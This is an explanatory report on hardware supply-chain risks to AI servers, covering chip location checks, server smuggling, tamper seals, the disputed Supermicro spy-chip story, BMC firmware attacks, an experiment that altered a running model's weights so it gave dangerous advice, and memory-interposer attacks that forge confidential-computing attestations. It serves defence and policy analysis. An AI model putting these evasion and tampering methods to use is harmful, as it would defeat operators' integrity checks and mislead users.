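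The resellers' searches are weak evidence of whether a buyer would find an implant. The resellers were looking for a separate object with its own battery and a radio strong enough to report its position from a lorry or a warehouse. An implant on a circuit board can be far smaller, draw its power from the server and stay silent until the server is in use. It is also unknown how many trackers the resellers missed.

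### The H20 and proposals for location checks

In July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor that would let someone access or control it remotely. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market and limited its performance to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American politicians' calls for location tracking in advanced chips. Nvidia strongly denied that its chips had backdoors. By August, according to the Hoover Institution's *China Urges Firms to Avoid Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Ends Ban*, Beijing was urging companies not to use the H20.

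The regulator published no analysis of a chip to support its suspicion, and China had a commercial reason to steer buyers towards domestic chips. Outsiders cannot fully verify Nvidia's denial either. But if every H20 had a backdoor, a Chinese laboratory could look for it in any H20.

The American proposals that worried the regulator would put a publicly known function in every exported chip of certain types. The function might have flaws, and a government might misuse it, but buyers would know it was there and could ask for its specification. A tracker or implant added to one shipment is hidden from the buyer and absent from other customers' machines. The trackers that Reuters described therefore do not show that Nvidia's chips have a backdoor, and a law requiring location checks would not reveal whether someone had altered a particular server.

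The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which eight House members from both parties introduced in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would have required companies such as Nvidia to build location verification into their chips before exporting them. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures such as periodic audits at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these and have a year to impose the requirement. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the bill: inspections, signed statements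 from companies, and signals from the chip itself.

The last of these could work by measuring delay. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no further away than

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. The real limit is nearer 1,000, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre. Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Singapore but is really in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. Its reply to a landmark in Singapore would take at least 25 milliseconds, and a smuggler can slow the reply down but cannot speed it up.

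The check has two obvious gaps. A different machine in Singapore could reply in the chip's place, unless the reply depends on a secret key that only the real chip holds. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, and the only clue would then be its failure to respond. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, which analyzes a draft of the bill, notes that the draft avoided mandatory kill switches and barred features that could disable a chip without due process. A chip that fails to respond might therefore prompt an inspection, but it would keep working.

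The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Dorsey (2026) points out in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have already demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100 chips. This makes "infeasible" hard to defend, although a demonstration on a few chips does not show how often the method would raise false alarms across hundreds of thousands of them.

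The proposal is now close to becoming law. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill that Congress passes every year. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill contained three measures on chips and that the House could vote on it within days. The Chip Security Act is one of the three, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), which cites Bloomberg. Beijing had objected in July to adding the three measures to the bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

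### Replica servers with real labels

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert American AI servers to China. The case shows why lawmakers wanted something better than paperwork and visits. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the American company that built the servers; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The department did not name the manufacturer, but it is widely believed to be Super Micro (also written Supermicro), which is not a defendant.

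Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of the servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming they were for its own use. A logistics firm then repackaged many of them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, while false records listed the Southeast Asian company as the final user. In a few weeks of April and May 2025 alone, servers worth at least $510 million went to China.

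The manufacturer had staff whose job was to prevent this, and they audited the warehouses in August 2025. According to the Justice Department, the conspirators had filled the warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of the servers that had already left. Some of the same replicas were used again when the Commerce Department later came to inspect, which suggests that the audit had not exposed them. Before that inspection, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker unpacking replicas, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers, and putting the replicas back in the manufacturer's boxes.

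Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice. He was also accused of lying to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection in December 2025, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. On 8 December they unsealed a further indictment, which accuses a Chinese electronics executive of diverting servers on behalf of a company called Megaspeed, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). International Business Times' *Nvidia's Huang Said 'Diversion Is Not Acceptable.'* (2026) describes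 the indictment as an expansion of the Super Micro case.

Nobody has alleged that the diverted servers contained implants, but the case shows that a serial number sticker doesn't prove a machine's identity, because someone can move it to another machine. The alleged smugglers did this to make worthless replicas pass for real servers. A spy could do the same with an altered server, but wouldn't need to if the server was genuine before it was altered, because it would already have the right sticker.

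An inspector could have exposed these replicas by switching them on, because they did not work. A more careful fraudster might use working servers with cheaper chips, and the inspector would then have to check which chips the machine reported. That report can be false if someone has rewritten the firmware. In a stronger, cryptographic test, the chip proves its identity with a secret key that can't be moved to another machine the way a label can.

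The brokers also knew about the Commerce Department's inspection in advance, so they could prepare the warehouse. Rehman, who professes no legal expertise, likewise objects that the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a smuggler who knows the date can move incriminating goods. The inspectors should also choose which machines to open, because if the warehouse staff choose, they can keep a few real servers at the front.

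### Custody records, seals, secret routes and locked lorries

A buyer cannot inspect every server down to its chips, so it makes sense to reduce the opportunities to alter servers in transit. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* lists several ways the company does this. Cisco traces products from component to finished goods, follows shipments in real time, keeps valuable materials apart and uses packaging designed to resist tampering. It also gives each product a permanent electronic identity during testing. This is Cisco's own account, and it includes no figures on how often these methods have caught anything.

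A chain-of-custody record lists everyone who has held a shipment. At each handover, both parties sign and note the time, the place, the condition of the packaging and the seal numbers. Such a record would make an operation like the NSA's harder to hide, since the diversion to a secret workshop would appear as missing hours or an unexplained stop. But the gap may be too short to notice. Bugging one of the Moscow typewriters took about half an hour, and a parcel can easily wait longer than that at an airport.

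The people who sign the record can also falsify it. A carrier that cooperates with an intelligence service can record an interception as an ordinary delay. Customs officers can lawfully hold and open a shipment, so a gap in the record may also have a legitimate explanation. In the Super Micro case, the alleged conspirators included people at both the seller and the buyer, and they produced documents that agreed with one another. The record is more useful to a buyer if its data come from independent sources, such as the carrier's scans, a location logger in the crate and the warehouse's own cameras.

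Tamper-evident seals are meant to show that someone has opened a package, but they cannot stop anyone from opening it. A simple one is a numbered strip that tears when somebody lifts it. A better one has a random pattern that is hard to reproduce, such as glitter set in clear resin. The sender photographs the pattern and sends the picture separately, and the buyer compares it with the seal on arrival. A seal like this on the server's case, as well as on the outer box, can also reveal tampering that happens after unpacking.

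An attacker with time and a workshop can try to remove a seal intact or copy it, and the NSA's photograph of people carefully opening a package suggests that TAO took care over this. The serial-number stickers in the New York case show that ordinary adhesive labels give little protection. Even a good seal fails if nobody checks it. Staff who unload hundreds of servers in a day may glance at the seals without comparing the numbers, and rough handling breaks some seals by accident. An operator has to decide in advance how to handle damaged seals, because if staff usually note the damage and install the server anyway, an attacker can just break the seal.

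Undisclosed routing is meant to keep attackers from knowing which boxes to open. Schneier (2015) reported in *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* that Cisco was sending some equipment to fake addresses. This makes sense given the Syrian case, in which the NSA knew who the customer was before it altered the equipment.

Hiding the destination can work because it forces an attacker to alter many servers to reach one customer. Suppose a maker ships 10,000 identical servers to a depot and only then picks 500 at random for an AI company. An attacker who alters one server on the way to the depot has a 5% chance of reaching that company. For a 95% chance, the attacker must alter 59 servers, and about 56 of those will go to other customers. If those customers inspected 5% of their servers and missed no alterations in those, they would have about a 94% chance of finding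 at least one altered server. Their inspections would therefore protect the AI company too, provided that everyone shared what they found.

Hiding the customer's identity is harder with AI servers than with routers. Large operators often order racks built to their own specification, so the design can reveal the customer. A delivery of several hundred racks to a known data centre is also difficult to disguise on the final leg. The manufacturer's order staff know the real destination, and a government may be able to make them disclose it. An attacker could also alter many servers and wait to see which ones connect from the customer's network, though this carries a higher risk of discovery.

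With sealed transport, the maker loads the servers into a locked vehicle or container at the factory and sends it straight to the data centre, with no stops at shared warehouses. Guards or a second driver can stay with it, and a tracker reports any detour. Many fewer people can reach the cargo, which protects it from thieves as well as spies. Sealed transport costs more than ordinary freight, but a single lorry can carry AI servers worth many millions of dollars.

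The location device reports where the container is, so it would not detect somebody opening the container without moving it. On an international route, border officials may break the seal whatever the contract says. The protection also covers only the journey from the factory. Network cards, power supplies and memory modules travel to the factory separately, often by ordinary freight, as do spare parts sent to the data centre months later and servers sent away for repair. An operator that pays for a guarded lorry from the factory but accepts replacement parts by courier leaves attackers an easier route. Those parts need their own checks on arrival, either by imaging or by a cryptographic test of identity.

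## The disputed spy chips on Supermicro server boards

Locking the lorry doesn't protect a server if someone altered its circuit board at the factory. *The Big Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2018), a Bloomberg Businessweek cover story published on 4 October 2018, reported that Chinese operatives had added spy chips to boards made for Supermicro, the American server maker. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report. Bloomberg has stood by it, but nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. The 2026 smuggling case over AI servers has no known connection with this story.

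### What Bloomberg reported

In 2015 Amazon was considering buying Elemental Technologies, a company in Portland, Oregon, that made software for compressing large video files. Elemental had national security contracts, and its software ran on servers that Supermicro assembled. According to Robertson and Riley, Amazon commissioned an outside security review, and Elemental sent several servers to Ontario, Canada, for testing. In the same account, the testers found a chip on the boards that was about the size of a grain of rice and was not in the design, and Amazon told the US authorities, who opened a secret investigation.

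The reporters' sources said that investigators had traced the chips to Chinese factories subcontracted by Supermicro, where Chinese military officers had allegedly bribed or threatened managers into adding them. The sources said the altered boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple, which had found such chips itself that summer. Meyer (2018), in *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware*, wrote that the chips were reportedly disguised as another type of component.

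A chip that small could not do much spying alone, so in Bloomberg's account it worked through the server's baseboard management controller (BMC). The chip altered a few instructions on their way to the processor, which made the server contact computers on the internet and prepared its operating system to accept more code from them.

Robertson and Riley said that 17 people, all anonymous, had confirmed parts of the story. Six were current or former senior national security officials, and others worked at Apple or in Amazon's cloud business. One source had seen a detailed report by Amazon's contractor. Another had seen photographs and X-ray images of the chips in a later report by Amazon's own security staff. Bloomberg published neither report, and its pictures of a tiny chip were illustrations.

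Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security and was one of the few experts the article named, had doubts about it. A few days after it was published, he told the podcast Risky Business that he had explained to the reporters how an implant might work in theory. He was uneasy because the published account matched his hypothetical examples so closely. The match raises the possibility that the reporters' questions shaped some of the technical detail. It doesn't show that the story was wrong, since a competent attacker might choose the method that an expert would suggest.

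Bloomberg published another article that week, this time naming its source, Yossi Appleboum, whose company sells tools for detecting rogue hardware. He said he had found an implant in the network connector of a Supermicro server at a large American telecoms company. His account involved a different component and customer, so it could not confirm what had happened at Amazon. Several big carriers said they had no such problem.

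In February 2021 Robertson and Riley returned to the subject in *The Long Hack*, for which they interviewed more than 50 people. They now presented the chips as one of three episodes. They reported that in 2010 the Pentagon found thousands of servers sending information about military networks to China because of code hidden in the firmware that starts the machine; that in 2014 hackers entered Intel's network through malware that a server downloaded from Supermicro's update site; and that in 2015 the FBI warned several companies about an extra chip on Supermicro boards.

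Only the 2015 episode concerns an added chip. Some sources now gave their names, among them a former security chief at a chip company who said he had heard about the implant in an official briefing. That makes it more likely that American officials were worried about such chips in 2015. However, he was describing what officials had told him, not a board he had examined. If the intelligence behind the briefings was wrong, everyone who attended one would repeat the same mistake. Supermicro dismissed the article as a jumble of inaccurate allegations and said the US government had never contacted it about them.

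### The denials and the outside audit

Bloomberg had printed the companies' replies in 2018. ePanorama's *Supply Chain Security is the Whole Enchilada* (2018) includes a ServeTheHome post whose author remarked on how strongly all three companies had rebutted the story. Companies often respond to reports of a breach by saying vaguely that they take security seriously, but these replies were specific.

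Amazon confirmed that it had commissioned an outside review of Elemental. But Steve Schmidt, then the chief information security officer of its cloud business, wrote that the review described four problems in a web application for managing Supermicro boards and contained nothing about chips or altered hardware. He added that Amazon had never found a malicious chip in any Elemental or Amazon system, and that Bloomberg had admitted it had not seen the review. According to emptywheel (2018), Supermicro had publicly disclosed flaws of this kind in a management-related web application in December 2013.

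Apple said that it had never found malicious chips or deliberately planted flaws in any server. It repeated this in a letter to Congress, adding that its security tools constantly scanned for the kind of outgoing traffic Bloomberg described and had found none. Apple also said that it was not under a gag order, and suggested that the story might have come from a 2016 incident in which staff found an infected driver (software that operates a piece of hardware) on one Supermicro server in a laboratory. Facebook acknowledged to Bloomberg that it had learned in 2015 of malicious software connected with Supermicro equipment.

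These denials are hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account. An operator could easily miss an implant, but Bloomberg's sources said Apple and Amazon had found the chips themselves. Either the sources were wrong or the companies made false statements, and a listed company takes a large legal risk if it lies to investors about something this serious. A secret investigation might explain a refusal to comment, but it doesn't explain detailed denials well. The companies did have a commercial reason to play down a breach, and the people who wrote the statements may not have known everything. Even so, the denials are stronger evidence than anonymous sources' recollections of unpublished reports.

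British and US officials cautiously sided with the companies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Department of Homeland Security said they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements. Schneier (2018), in *Chinese Supply Chain Hardware Attack*, wrote drily that the two agencies "claim to believe the tech companies". Neither agency said it had examined any boards. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, went a little further and said he had seen no evidence of the alleged tampering. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said he could find nothing to support the story and asked anyone with first-hand knowledge to come forward. Both men would probably have known about an investigation as large as the one Bloomberg described, although officials sometimes conceal such things.

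Supermicro also paid for an outside investigation. In December 2018 it told customers that the investigators had tested a representative sample of its boards and found no malicious hardware. The sample included the type of board shown in Bloomberg's article, boards of the kinds that Apple and Amazon had bought, and newer boards. Reuters identified the investigators as Nardello & Co and reported that they had also checked the design files and looked for unexpected outgoing signals.

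The audit is evidence against widespread tampering, but Supermicro chose and paid the auditors, did not publish their full report, and did not state in its letter how many boards they tested. If 1% of boards had an added chip, a random sample of 50 would have only about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 95% chance would require a sample of about 300. A sample of the right models could also miss tampering confined to one customer's deliveries in 2015. Checking the design files would not reveal such tampering either, because in Bloomberg's account the factories added a part that was not in the approved design.

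### The missing chip

No board, chip, X-ray image or laboratory report from the alleged attack has become public. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, called the attack plausible but did not think it had happened. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on many boards, a photograph of one would already have appeared. He wrote this eight weeks after Bloomberg's article, and his argument has become stronger since, because operators replace servers every few years and many of the old ones reach the second-hand market, where any researcher can buy one.

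A single well-documented board could settle the matter in Bloomberg's favour. Its owner would need purchase and custody records to show that nobody had added the chip later as a hoax. Independent laboratories could then compare the board with others of the same revision, open the chip, and observe what it did to the signals passing through it. An unexpected component alone would not prove tampering, because manufacturers substitute parts and make undocumented changes for ordinary reasons.

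Proving that the attack never happened is much harder, because one clean board doesn't rule out tampering on others. The most useful document would be the contractor's review of Elemental. Amazon and Bloomberg's sources both referred to an outside report, but disagreed about whether it described altered hardware or faulty software. If Amazon published the review, the contractor confirmed that it was complete, and it described only faulty software, the central episode would lose much of its support. A source could still claim that a different report existed.

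### Why attackers want the BMC

Whether such a chip could work is a separate question. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, found the story plausible in 2018, partly because the BMC is so powerful. An administrator can use it to restart a server, install firmware and view the server's screen from another building. Nvidia's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that the BMC runs independently of the main operating system, often outside the view of ordinary security monitoring. Reinstalling the operating system therefore does not remove an attacker from the BMC. Nvidia's DGX H100 AI servers also rely on a BMC.

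A small implant that can alter the code the BMC runs doesn't need its own radio, network connection or powerful processor, because the BMC already has what a spy would want.

An attacker may not need an implant either. Nvidia's security researchers examined a widely used BMC firmware package from American Megatrends (AMI), found 18 vulnerabilities, and built nine working attacks that exploited them. Once they controlled the BMC, they used its remote screen and keyboard to get into the server's main operating system without a password. They could also switch off Secure Boot, which lets a computer start only approved software. The researchers reported the flaws to AMI, which prepared fixes.

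Attackers have already used such flaws. Cyber Security News describes a vulnerability in AMI's firmware, disclosed in March 2025, that lets a remote attacker bypass the BMC's login. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, reportedly the first BMC flaw on the list. The danger is greater where successive customers rent the same whole server. Eclypsium found in 2019 that a customer could leave malicious code in a rented server's BMC that would still be there for the next customer.

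All this supports Schneier's other objection to the Bloomberg story, that there are easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor. Someone who uses a firmware flaw doesn't have to bribe a factory manager and leaves no strange component for an inspector to find. But an added chip has the advantage that it can survive an update. Administrators can replace malicious firmware with a clean copy, whereas a chip could alter the clean copy each time the BMC loaded it.

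### Hudson's and Elkins's implants

Trammell Hudson, a security researcher, tested the idea on a real Supermicro board and presented the results at a hacker conference in Germany in December 2018. He replaced a tiny resistor on the path between the BMC and its firmware memory with a programmable chip, which acted as an interposer. The chip changed some of the data as the BMC read it, so the BMC ran instructions Hudson had chosen. The stored firmware stayed the same, so an inspector who removed the memory chip and read it separately would have found nothing wrong.

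Hudson's chip was slightly less than 2.5 millimetres across, about twice the width of the resistor, and he connected it with conspicuous wires and clips. He told Wired in 2019 that an attacker could have a custom chip made much smaller than a grain of rice. That would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars, which is little for an intelligence service. Hudson showed that a tiny component in the right place could take over a Supermicro BMC, which was the most doubtful technical part of Bloomberg's account. He did not show that anyone could add it to boards on a production line without the factory's tests or staff noticing. Nor did he test whether it could contact an attacker from inside a well-run data centre, where the BMC should have no route to the internet.

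In October 2019 Wired reported on a cheaper demonstration by Monta Elkins of FoxGuard, a security company. He added a chip from a $2 hobby board to a second-hand Cisco firewall, a device that controls the traffic between networks. Apart from the firewall, he spent less than $200, including $150 on a soldering tool and $40 on a microscope. When the firewall started, the chip imitated an administrator connected to the firewall's maintenance port and used the password-recovery feature to create a new account. An attacker could then use that account to change the firewall's settings and allow remote access.

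Elkins's chip was about five millimetres across, and he soldered it to the board without extra wires. Most administrators would probably overlook it, but someone comparing the board with a photograph of a standard one should notice it. He chose that firewall because it was the cheapest he could find, and the attack relied on a recovery feature that another product might lack or protect better. The price also does not include his years of experience. He proved that an implant can be cheap if the attacker has the device on a workbench, as the NSA did with the shipments it intercepted.

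Both men built their own implants and installed them in their own equipment; neither had a chip from the alleged Chinese operation. Elkins did not use a Supermicro board or a BMC. Their results refute the argument that Bloomberg's story must be false because such an implant is impossible, but they are not evidence that Chinese officers bribed a factory manager in or before 2015, or that Amazon found a chip.

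### Changing a model's answers from below the operating system

An intruder at this level could do more than steal an AI company's data. On 29 October 2026 Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, a report on an experiment in altering a model while it was running. Nvidia worked with Eclypsium on the experiment, according to the company's announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026). CNN first reported the experiment in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026).

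The attack exploits a gap in how operators usually check a model. They may verify the weights file before loading it, for example by comparing its hash with the expected one. The server then copies the weights into its own memory or the GPU's. The report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), warns that a component with enough privileges can alter them there after the checks are over. The file on disk still matches its hash, but the running model is no longer the one the operator approved.

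After the researchers remotely changed the model's weights, it gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan and advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. According to the Taiwanese news article *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), such an attack takes less than a minute and users would not notice it.

According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish summary of CNN's report, the attacker must already have access to either the BMC or the data processing unit (DPU), and protective settings must be off. A DPU is a network card with its own processor, which takes over networking and storage work from the server's main processor. From a compromised DPU, the attacker could read and change code and data in the server's memory. The attack therefore targeted the hardware and firmware around the model, and did not require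 deceptive prompts or bad training examples.

The researchers were testing what an attacker could do with compromised infrastructure. They did not find an implant in an Nvidia server or an attack of this kind on a real AI service. Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Such protections typically limit each card to the memory it needs. Eclypsium answered that security controls work only as well as operators configure them. Both positions can be true, and a buyer's practical concern is whether the protections are switched on in every server.

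Neither 何 nor Kalaycı names the model or gives the probabilities before and after the change, so it is hard to judge how far the result applies to the largest models. If a model's weights are published, an attacker can work out the changes on their own identical copy. If the model is secret and spread over many GPUs, the attacker would first have to obtain the weights or experiment on the running system, where mistakes might attract attention. Two striking answers also do not show how reliably the altered model repeated them, or whether its other answers got worse.

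Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a platform for checking AI servers, including their GPUs and BMCs. Eclypsium (2025) also announced that it had joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups, and Nvidia has a new security platform of its own to promote. But Nvidia had little reason to help exaggerate a weakness demonstrated on its own equipment. Two independent hardware security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request, and both considered them credible.

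Together, the experiments demonstrate most of the steps by which a tiny chip could make a model give a false answer. Hudson's chip took over a BMC, Nvidia's researchers got from a BMC into the main operating system, and Eclypsium changed a model's weights in memory. Nobody appears to have done all of this on one machine, and each step depended on particular equipment and settings. Most attackers would have no reason to start with a chip. Geller describes the host machine, with its operating system and graphics drivers, as the easiest target for altering a model.

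An operator could look for this kind of change by giving every server the same test questions and comparing the answers. This would quickly reveal a crude alteration but might miss a narrow one, because a model altered only on the subject of Taiwan could answer everything else normally. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word would be more sensitive than comparing the finished text, since even a small change to the weights tends to shift those probabilities. Genuine servers can also differ slightly because of rounding, so the operator would have to measure that normal variation first.

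## Circuits added between a server's memory and its motherboard

Encrypting a server's memory may not stop attacks such as Eclypsium's, in which somebody changes a model's weights after the server has loaded them. Many server processors now encrypt memory as part of confidential computing, but between December 2024 and October 2025, university researchers published four attacks that defeated this protection. One required only a change to the data stored on a memory module, and the other three used an interposer between a module and its slot.

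### What confidential computing promises an AI customer

Suppose an AI company rents servers from a cloud provider to run its model. The company can encrypt the weights on disk and on the network, but the processor must decrypt them before computing with them. On an ordinary server, the provider's hypervisor, the software that divides a machine among several customers, can read the decrypted weights. A dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor can read them too.

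Confidential computing is meant to keep them all out of a protected area, the trusted execution environment (TEE). Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* page lists training proprietary AI models as one use of TEEs. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, protects a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. Intel's TDX does the same, while its older SGX protects part of a single program. Nvidia's GPUs have their own confidential mode, but it depends on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor.

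*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to AMD's version, describes three promises. The hypervisor cannot read the customer's memory, the customer's software can detect tampering with that memory, and the customer can obtain an attestation, signed by the chip, of which software started in the virtual machine. AMD does not promise that the machine will keep running, since the provider can always switch it off.

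Data is unencrypted inside the processor. The memory modules are separate circuit boards that plug into the motherboard, so the processor encrypts data before sending it to them and decrypts it when it returns. Without this encryption, anyone who tapped the connections could read the model's weights, even if the processor kept the hypervisor out. The server's operator has physical access and plenty of time, so a customer who distrusts the operator depends heavily on this encryption.

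### How encrypted memory can give secrets away

A simple example is a memory with two addresses, each holding one word. The processor combines each word with its address and a secret key to produce a code, which it stores. The same word at the same address always produces the same code.

| Moment | Address 1 | Address 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | YES, stored as K7 | YES, stored as P2 |
| 2 | NO, stored as M4 | YES, stored as P2 |
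| 3 | YES, stored as K7 | NO, stored as R9 |

Someone watching the connections sees only the codes. YES has different codes at addresses 1 and 2, so the watcher learns nothing by comparing them. But K7 appears at address 1 at both moment 1 and moment 3, so the watcher can tell that the word was the same both times. If they learn what K7 means, perhaps by getting the software to store a known word at address 1, they can recognise that word there from then on. Intel (2025) describes the result as a dictionary for turning encrypted values back into the original data.

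The dictionary works only where the memory holds one of a few likely values. These processors encrypt 16 bytes at a time, or eight 16-bit model weights, which have too many possible combinations to list. The intermediate values produced when signing a message with a secret key can be much more predictable, and someone who recognises enough of them can work out the key.

An interposer that can change signals as well as read them can also give the processor old data, because the processor keeps no record of which code it stored last. Suppose address 2 holds the answer to whether a certain user may export the weights. The answer is first YES, stored as the code P2, and changes to NO at moment 3. The interposer has kept a copy of P2 and returns it the next time the processor reads that address. The processor decrypts P2 correctly and gets YES. The attacker does not need the secret key and only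 has to know that P2 was there before the change.

The processor may also be set up for the wrong memory size, so that two addresses lead to the same cell. Engineers call such addresses aliases. For example, if the processor is set up for four addresses but the memory has only two cells, address 3 could lead to the first cell and address 4 to the second. If the processor bars the hypervisor from address 2 but lets it use address 4, the hypervisor can still copy the code out of the second cell and put it back later.

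### BadRAM, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

The four attacks exploited these weaknesses on different processors and two generations of server memory, DDR4 and the newer DDR5.

| Attack | Memory | Processors | Equipment cost | Physical access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | DDR4, DDR5 | AMD EPYC, 3rd and 4th generation | About $10 | Once, to a memory module | False SEV-SNP attestation |
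| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | Under $1,000 | Interposer in the running server | Theft of an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation; AMD EPYC with SEV-SNP | Under €50 | Interposer in the running server | Access to SGX memory; SEV-SNP compromised |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, and Xeon 6; AMD EPYC with SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Interposer in the running server | Theft of keys, including Intel attestation keys |

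*BadRAM* (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) showed how to create aliases like those in the toy example without an interposer. Every memory module has a small chip that reports the module's size to the server at startup. Rewriting that chip so that it reports more memory than the module has creates the aliases. AMD's processors store an encrypted fingerprint of each virtual machine's software in ordinary memory. By restoring an old copy of that fingerprint through an alias, an attacker could run altered software while the attestation still described the approved version.

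A module altered in this way has no added part that an X-ray could reveal. According to AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing*, an attacker who controls the operating system can make the change without touching the module if its maker left the chip unlocked. AMD rated the flaw as medium severity, recommended modules with locked chips, and released new firmware that checks for aliases each time the server starts. The attestation includes the result, so a remote customer can see whether the check passed.

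In the WireTap attack, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used an interposer that read memory traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the interposer could be built from second-hand electronics. The team recorded encrypted memory traffic while Intel's signing program was producing attestations on an SGX server, and used repeated values in it to recover the signing key. The program already used the standard defence of taking the same amount of time whatever the key, but that does not hide repeated values in memory. An attacker with the key could sign any statement in that machine's name.

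Battering RAM came from researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, several of whom had worked on BadRAM. Its interposer passes every signal through unchanged while the server starts, so the new check for aliases finds nothing. It later starts sending some addresses to the wrong place. KU Leuven says the interposer costs less than 50 euros.

The damage was greater on Intel's processors because all SGX programs on a processor share one encryption key. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Intel engineers that the company first published in 2021, explains this design. If an attacker redirects a victim's data to their own SGX program, the processor decrypts it. Intel acknowledges that the researchers could read and write protected memory at will. AMD gives each virtual machine its own key, so data moved from one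 to another decrypts to nonsense. But an attacker can still restore old data within one virtual machine, which makes the BadRAM attack on attestation possible again.

The TEE.fail attack extended WireTap to DDR5 memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice, lists three newer generations of Xeon as affected. The researchers obtained attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post about the consequences, says that the attack took about 15 minutes and that the team forged a TDX attestation that Intel's checks placed at the highest level of trust, even though its software fingerprints were meaningless.

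AMD's attestation key is better protected because a separate security processor on the chip does the signing. On AMD's servers, the team instead took keys from software inside the protected virtual machines. This worked even with AMD's ciphertext hiding switched on, because that feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but the same encrypted data still crosses the connections where the interposer sits.

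### Valid-looking proof from an unprotected GPU server

The stolen keys also undermined attestation for Nvidia's GPUs. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that attackers could use the keys to run AI workloads "without any TEE protections". This did not require extracting a key from the GPU.

A customer who wants to use a confidential GPU needs evidence that the GPU is genuine and has approved firmware, which the GPU can provide in a signed report. The customer also needs evidence from the main processor that the virtual machine sending data to the GPU is protected. Someone with a stolen Intel key can forge the processor's evidence for a virtual machine that has no protection. The GPU's report can still be genuine, because it doesn't cover the virtual machine.

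A company that wants to copy its customers' models could rent out "confidential" GPU servers at a low price. It would use an interposer to extract the attestation key from one Intel server in a back room, then sign with that key for its other servers, which run with the protections off. A customer would check the signatures, find them valid and send over the weights, which the company would read from ordinary memory. Inspectors who opened every GPU server would find no interposer, because the only one is in the back room.

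All four studies were done in laboratories, and none of the teams reported finding such a circuit in a customer's server. The TEE.fail researchers tried their forged attestations on a non-production copy of one cryptocurrency service and on the test network of another. Some of the attacks also require control of the server's operating system. AMD describes the Battering RAM attacker as privileged, and the TEE.fail attacker must control the kernel, the core of the operating system. A dishonest operator already has that control, but an outsider who had only planted an interposer would still have to break into the server's software.

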